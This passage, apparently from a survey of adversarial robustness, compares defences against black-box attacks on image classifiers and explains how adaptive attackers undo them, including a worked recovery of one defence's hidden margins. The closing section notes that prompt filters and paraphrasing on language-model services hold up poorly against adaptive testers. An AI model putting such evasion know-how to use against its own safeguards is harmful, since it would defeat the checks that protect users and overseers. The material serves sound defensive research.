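Noise this small has little effect on accuracy for ordinary images. Byun and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5%. On CIFAR-10, it changed the label of about 2% of unaltered images but about a quarter of the images submitted by label-only attacks, because these attacks work close to the class boundary. On 250 ImageNet images, with 20,000 queries for each, the noise cut the average success rate of six query attacks from 87.9% to 10.0%.

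The noise barely affects a white-box attacker, who computes the slope directly instead of subtracting scores. The slope is usually almost the same a tiny distance away.

### What happens when the attacker adapts to the noise?

The attacker can take larger steps or repeat each query and average the answers. Larger steps need no extra queries, but the margin isn't linear over long distances. Qin and colleagues found that raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of one gradient-estimating attack on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%. Averaging takes many queries. Reducing the ratio in the example from 14 to 1.4 takes 100 repetitions.

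*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) estimates that adding noise to the model's output scores could raise the number of queries an attack needs to $10^{15}$ or more. This estimate is based on a simplified model of an attack, and it is implausible for moderate noise because an attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the scores from repeated queries.

Qin and colleagues also tuned the step size and number of repetitions for each attack. The tuned Square Attack succeeded on 89.9% of images against an ImageNet network defended with input noise. Successful attacks took 82 queries on average, compared with 77 for the undefended network, so the noise barely slowed this attack. The noise worked better against Bandits, which estimates gradients and succeeded on only 46.4% of images.

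The noise was more useful on adversarially trained networks, which tolerate more of it. It reduced the tuned Square Attack's success rate from 50.1% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.1% to 61.4% on ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy fell by 2.1 and 3.5 points, respectively.

Byun and colleagues tested whether averaging helps HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, by taking a majority vote over repeated queries. With a total of 10,000 queries, taking five votes per image lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 22.7% to 18.2%, and they concluded that averaging is of limited use. But in their tests with 200,000 queries, taking 20 votes raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%.

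### Falsifying the scores

A defender can also change the scores without changing the top label, so accuracy stays the same. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the first class leads the second by 0.20 in probability with a factor of 0.5, and by 0.90 with a factor of 3. The attacker can't tell whether the lead changed because of the perturbation or the scaling.

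Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) instead reports scores that make the margin seem to rise over some stretches where it really falls. Javeri and colleagues' gradient confusion method returns false probabilities that point the attacker's estimated gradient away from the true one. The table gives the attack success rates they measured against these methods on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image.

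| Defence | Square Attack | Bandits | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.0% | – |
| Noise on the input | 80.5% | 41.5% | 1 point |
| Noise on the logits | 64.1% | 47.7% | 0.6 points |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 25.1% | 0 |
| AAA | 43.4% | 38.1% | 0.1 points |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 28.1% | 0 |

The number of queries per successful attack can be misleading here. For the Square Attack, it fell from 112 on the undefended network to 11 under gradient confusion because the attack succeeded mainly on the easiest images. The average left out the images on which it had used all 1,000 queries without success.

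Most of these defences look weaker when the attacker knows how they work. Against AAA, Dashtbani and colleagues reversed the direction of the search whenever it got stuck, which raised the Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4% within 10,000 queries. Their own defence did better when the attacker repeated each query ten times and averaged the results, with an attack success rate of 42.5%, but 100 repetitions raised the rate to about 73%. This undermines their suggestion that the defence makes the model robust rather than merely delaying the attack.

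Dashtbani and colleagues tested random scaling only against averaging, but a loss that is unaffected by scale is a more obvious attack. In their threat model, the attacker sees the scaled logits. AutoAttack includes a loss based on a ratio of logit differences, which has the same value whatever the scale, so an attacker who used it could ignore the defence.

Fu and colleagues designed their defence with adaptive attackers in mind. It divides the possible margins into bands of width 6 and reports a false margin from the same band as the true one. About half of the true margins map to the upper 70% of the band in their original order, and the rest map to the lower 30% in reverse order. This traps attackers whether they try to lower the margin or raise it. On ImageNet with 2,500 queries, the defended network kept 60.9% accuracy under the worst of four search strategies, compared with 36.8% for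 the better version of AAA.

The argument assumes that the attacker can't tell which part of the band a reported margin comes from. Yet the two parts don't overlap. In the band from 6 to 12, they meet at 7.8. A true margin of 8 appears as either 7.2 or 9.2, and anyone who knows the band width and the 30% setting can undo both:

$$6 + \frac{7.8 - 7.2}{0.3} = 8, \qquad 6 + \frac{9.2 - 7.8}{0.7} = 8.$$

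An attacker who knows the defence's two secret numbers can recover the true margin from a single query and then attack as if there were no defence. The 60.9% therefore depends on keeping those numbers secret, and Fu and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

Nobody yet knows how gradient confusion would do against an attack designed for it. Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive versions of the Square Attack on an ImageNet network, but they report success rates of 24.0% and 30.1%, lower than the 33.8% for the ordinary version. One of the adaptive versions averaged repeated answers, which only wastes queries when the defence isn't random.

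### Attacks that ignore the scores

Defences that falsify only the scores don't change any labels, so every adversarial example still fools the model. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge that their methods don't stop label-only attacks. These attacks usually need more queries than score-based ones, though HopSkipJump often needs only a few thousand on an undefended network. If a service returns only labels, attackers already have to use label-only attacks, so falsifying the scores adds no protection.

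An attacker with a good substitute model may not need to query the target. Qin and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their study because the target's training data is usually hard to get. That is an obstacle for large models, but much less of one for simple digit classifiers.

Byun and colleagues didn't expect their noise to stop transfer, and they tested it against an attack that combines queries with gradients from substitute models. Noise alone was not an effective defence. Adding adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%, or to 16.4% excluding images the model got wrong before the attack.

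### When is a higher cost worth having?

A defence that raises the attacker's costs can be useful even if it removes no adversarial examples. Suppose a service charges a tenth of a cent per query and an attack takes 5,000 queries, so each adversarial example costs $5. That would deter a spammer who needs a new picture for every message and earns a few cents from each, but not someone altering a cheque for $1,000. It also does little to deter an attacker who can reuse one example, for instance by sending thousands of people the same malicious file once it gets past a filter.

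Dashtbani and colleagues point out that extra queries also give the defender more chances to notice the attack. Some detection systems look for long runs of similar images. Qin and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which forces the defender to store and compare a long history. An attacker can also split the queries between accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account, a 10,000-query attack needs ten accounts.

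Input noise takes one line of code and reduces accuracy only slightly, so it is a reasonable addition to an adversarially trained model behind a query limit. Falsifying scores is harder to justify, because users who rely on the scores get wrong ones. Under gradient confusion, the reported probabilities for ImageNet images differed from the true ones by 0.58 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2.

### Filtering and altering prompts

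Services built on language models use related defences. A filter, often a smaller language model, can reject prompts that seem harmful or contain strings unlike ordinary text. Another model can paraphrase the prompt, which changes the exact wording an attack may depend on. A service can also make several copies of the prompt, change random characters in each, and choose its response by majority. As with images, stricter filters reject more legitimate requests, and heavier changes can make the answers worse.

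In general, these defences have done well against fixed collections of known attack prompts and considerably worse against testers who adapted to them.
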